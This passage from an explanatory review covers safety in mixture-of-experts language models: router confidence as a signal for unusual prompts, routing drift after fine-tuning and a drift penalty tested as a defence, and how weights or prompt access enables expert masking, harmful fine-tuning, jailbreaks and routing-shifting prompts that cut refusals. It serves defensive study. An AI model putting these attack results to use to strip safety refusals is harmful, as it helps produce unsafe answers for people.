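A simpler signal is the probability a router gives its top expert, which fell when Wang and colleagues scrambled a text. They propose that unusual text produces hidden states that align less well with the directions the router uses to score experts, which makes the scores more even. They did not test harmful prompts or measure how reliably a low top probability identifies unusual text.

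*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measured a related signal, the entropy of expert selection, which is higher when the router spreads probability more evenly across experts. A standard router's entropy distinguished familiar questions from those in four other datasets with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68. Routers modified to estimate the variance of their own scores reached 0.84 on medical questions, but stayed near 0.61 on easy science questions.

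Flagging prompts with low router confidence might therefore catch some garbled ones, but a fluently written harmful request need not lower that confidence. This check could also flag a damaged document or a harmless message in a rare language.

#### Routing drift after fine-tuning

Anyone who holds the weights can also compare a model's routing before and after fine-tuning. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, define the drift on a harmful request x as

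$$d(x)=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{before}}(x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{after}}(x)\right),$$

where p is the router's distribution over experts at the request's last token. In three models, drift grew during training and was strongly correlated with the share of unsafe answers. Both also rose when the training data were harmless, though by less. The correlation is weak evidence of a causal link, because many things change steadily as training goes on.

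Kim and colleagues then added a penalty on routing drift, calculated from 100 harmful requests. Fine-tuning OLMoE on 5,000 summarisation examples mixed with 500 harmful ones raised unsafe answers from 0% to 62% without the penalty, but only to 5% with it. The penalty made the summaries only slightly worse and added about 2% to training time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples alone, it reduced unsafe answers from 67% to 4%.

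This is better evidence that routing matters, but the penalty can affect more than expert selection. Router scores depend on the hidden state, so training that preserves the scores also preserves part of the hidden state on harmful requests. A control experiment could instead penalise changes to the hidden state in an equal number of directions that the router ignores. This would show whether the protection comes from routing or from keeping the hidden states similar.

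Routing drift shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, full fine-tuning changed the routing and made the model refuse more often. RASA increased refusals about as much with far less drift, and *RARE* reduced them with almost none. Providers should therefore test the model's answers whether drift is high or low.

### Access to weights and access by prompt alone

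Anyone with a model's weights can mask experts, change router scores or retrain the model. A customer of a hosted model can only write prompts, while the provider controls the router and can record which experts it selects. Fine-tuning services fall in between, because customers supply the training data but the provider runs the training and can add a penalty such as the one Kim and colleagues tested.

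Masking experts is therefore a risk for open-weight models, but fine-tuning is a larger one. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on 500 harmful examples raised the share of unsafe answers from 2% to 84%, a much bigger change than masking caused in any of the four models in *SAFEX*. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from dense models too, so protecting the router would not make open weights safe.

Changing the prompt alone can also have a larger effect than masking experts. Jailbreaks lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate by 48.4 points, while masking 12 experts lowered it by 22 points. The model used different experts on the jailbreaks, but this may be a side effect of the changed wording rather than the reason it refused less often.

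The same jailbreak test lowered refusals by only 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, a dense model. *SAFEX* cites this as evidence that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable. But the dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters per token, so comparing one pair of models can't show how much of the gap is due to routing.

Prompts can also be optimised to shift routing. In a test that required access to the weights, Liang and colleagues found that such prompts succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA.
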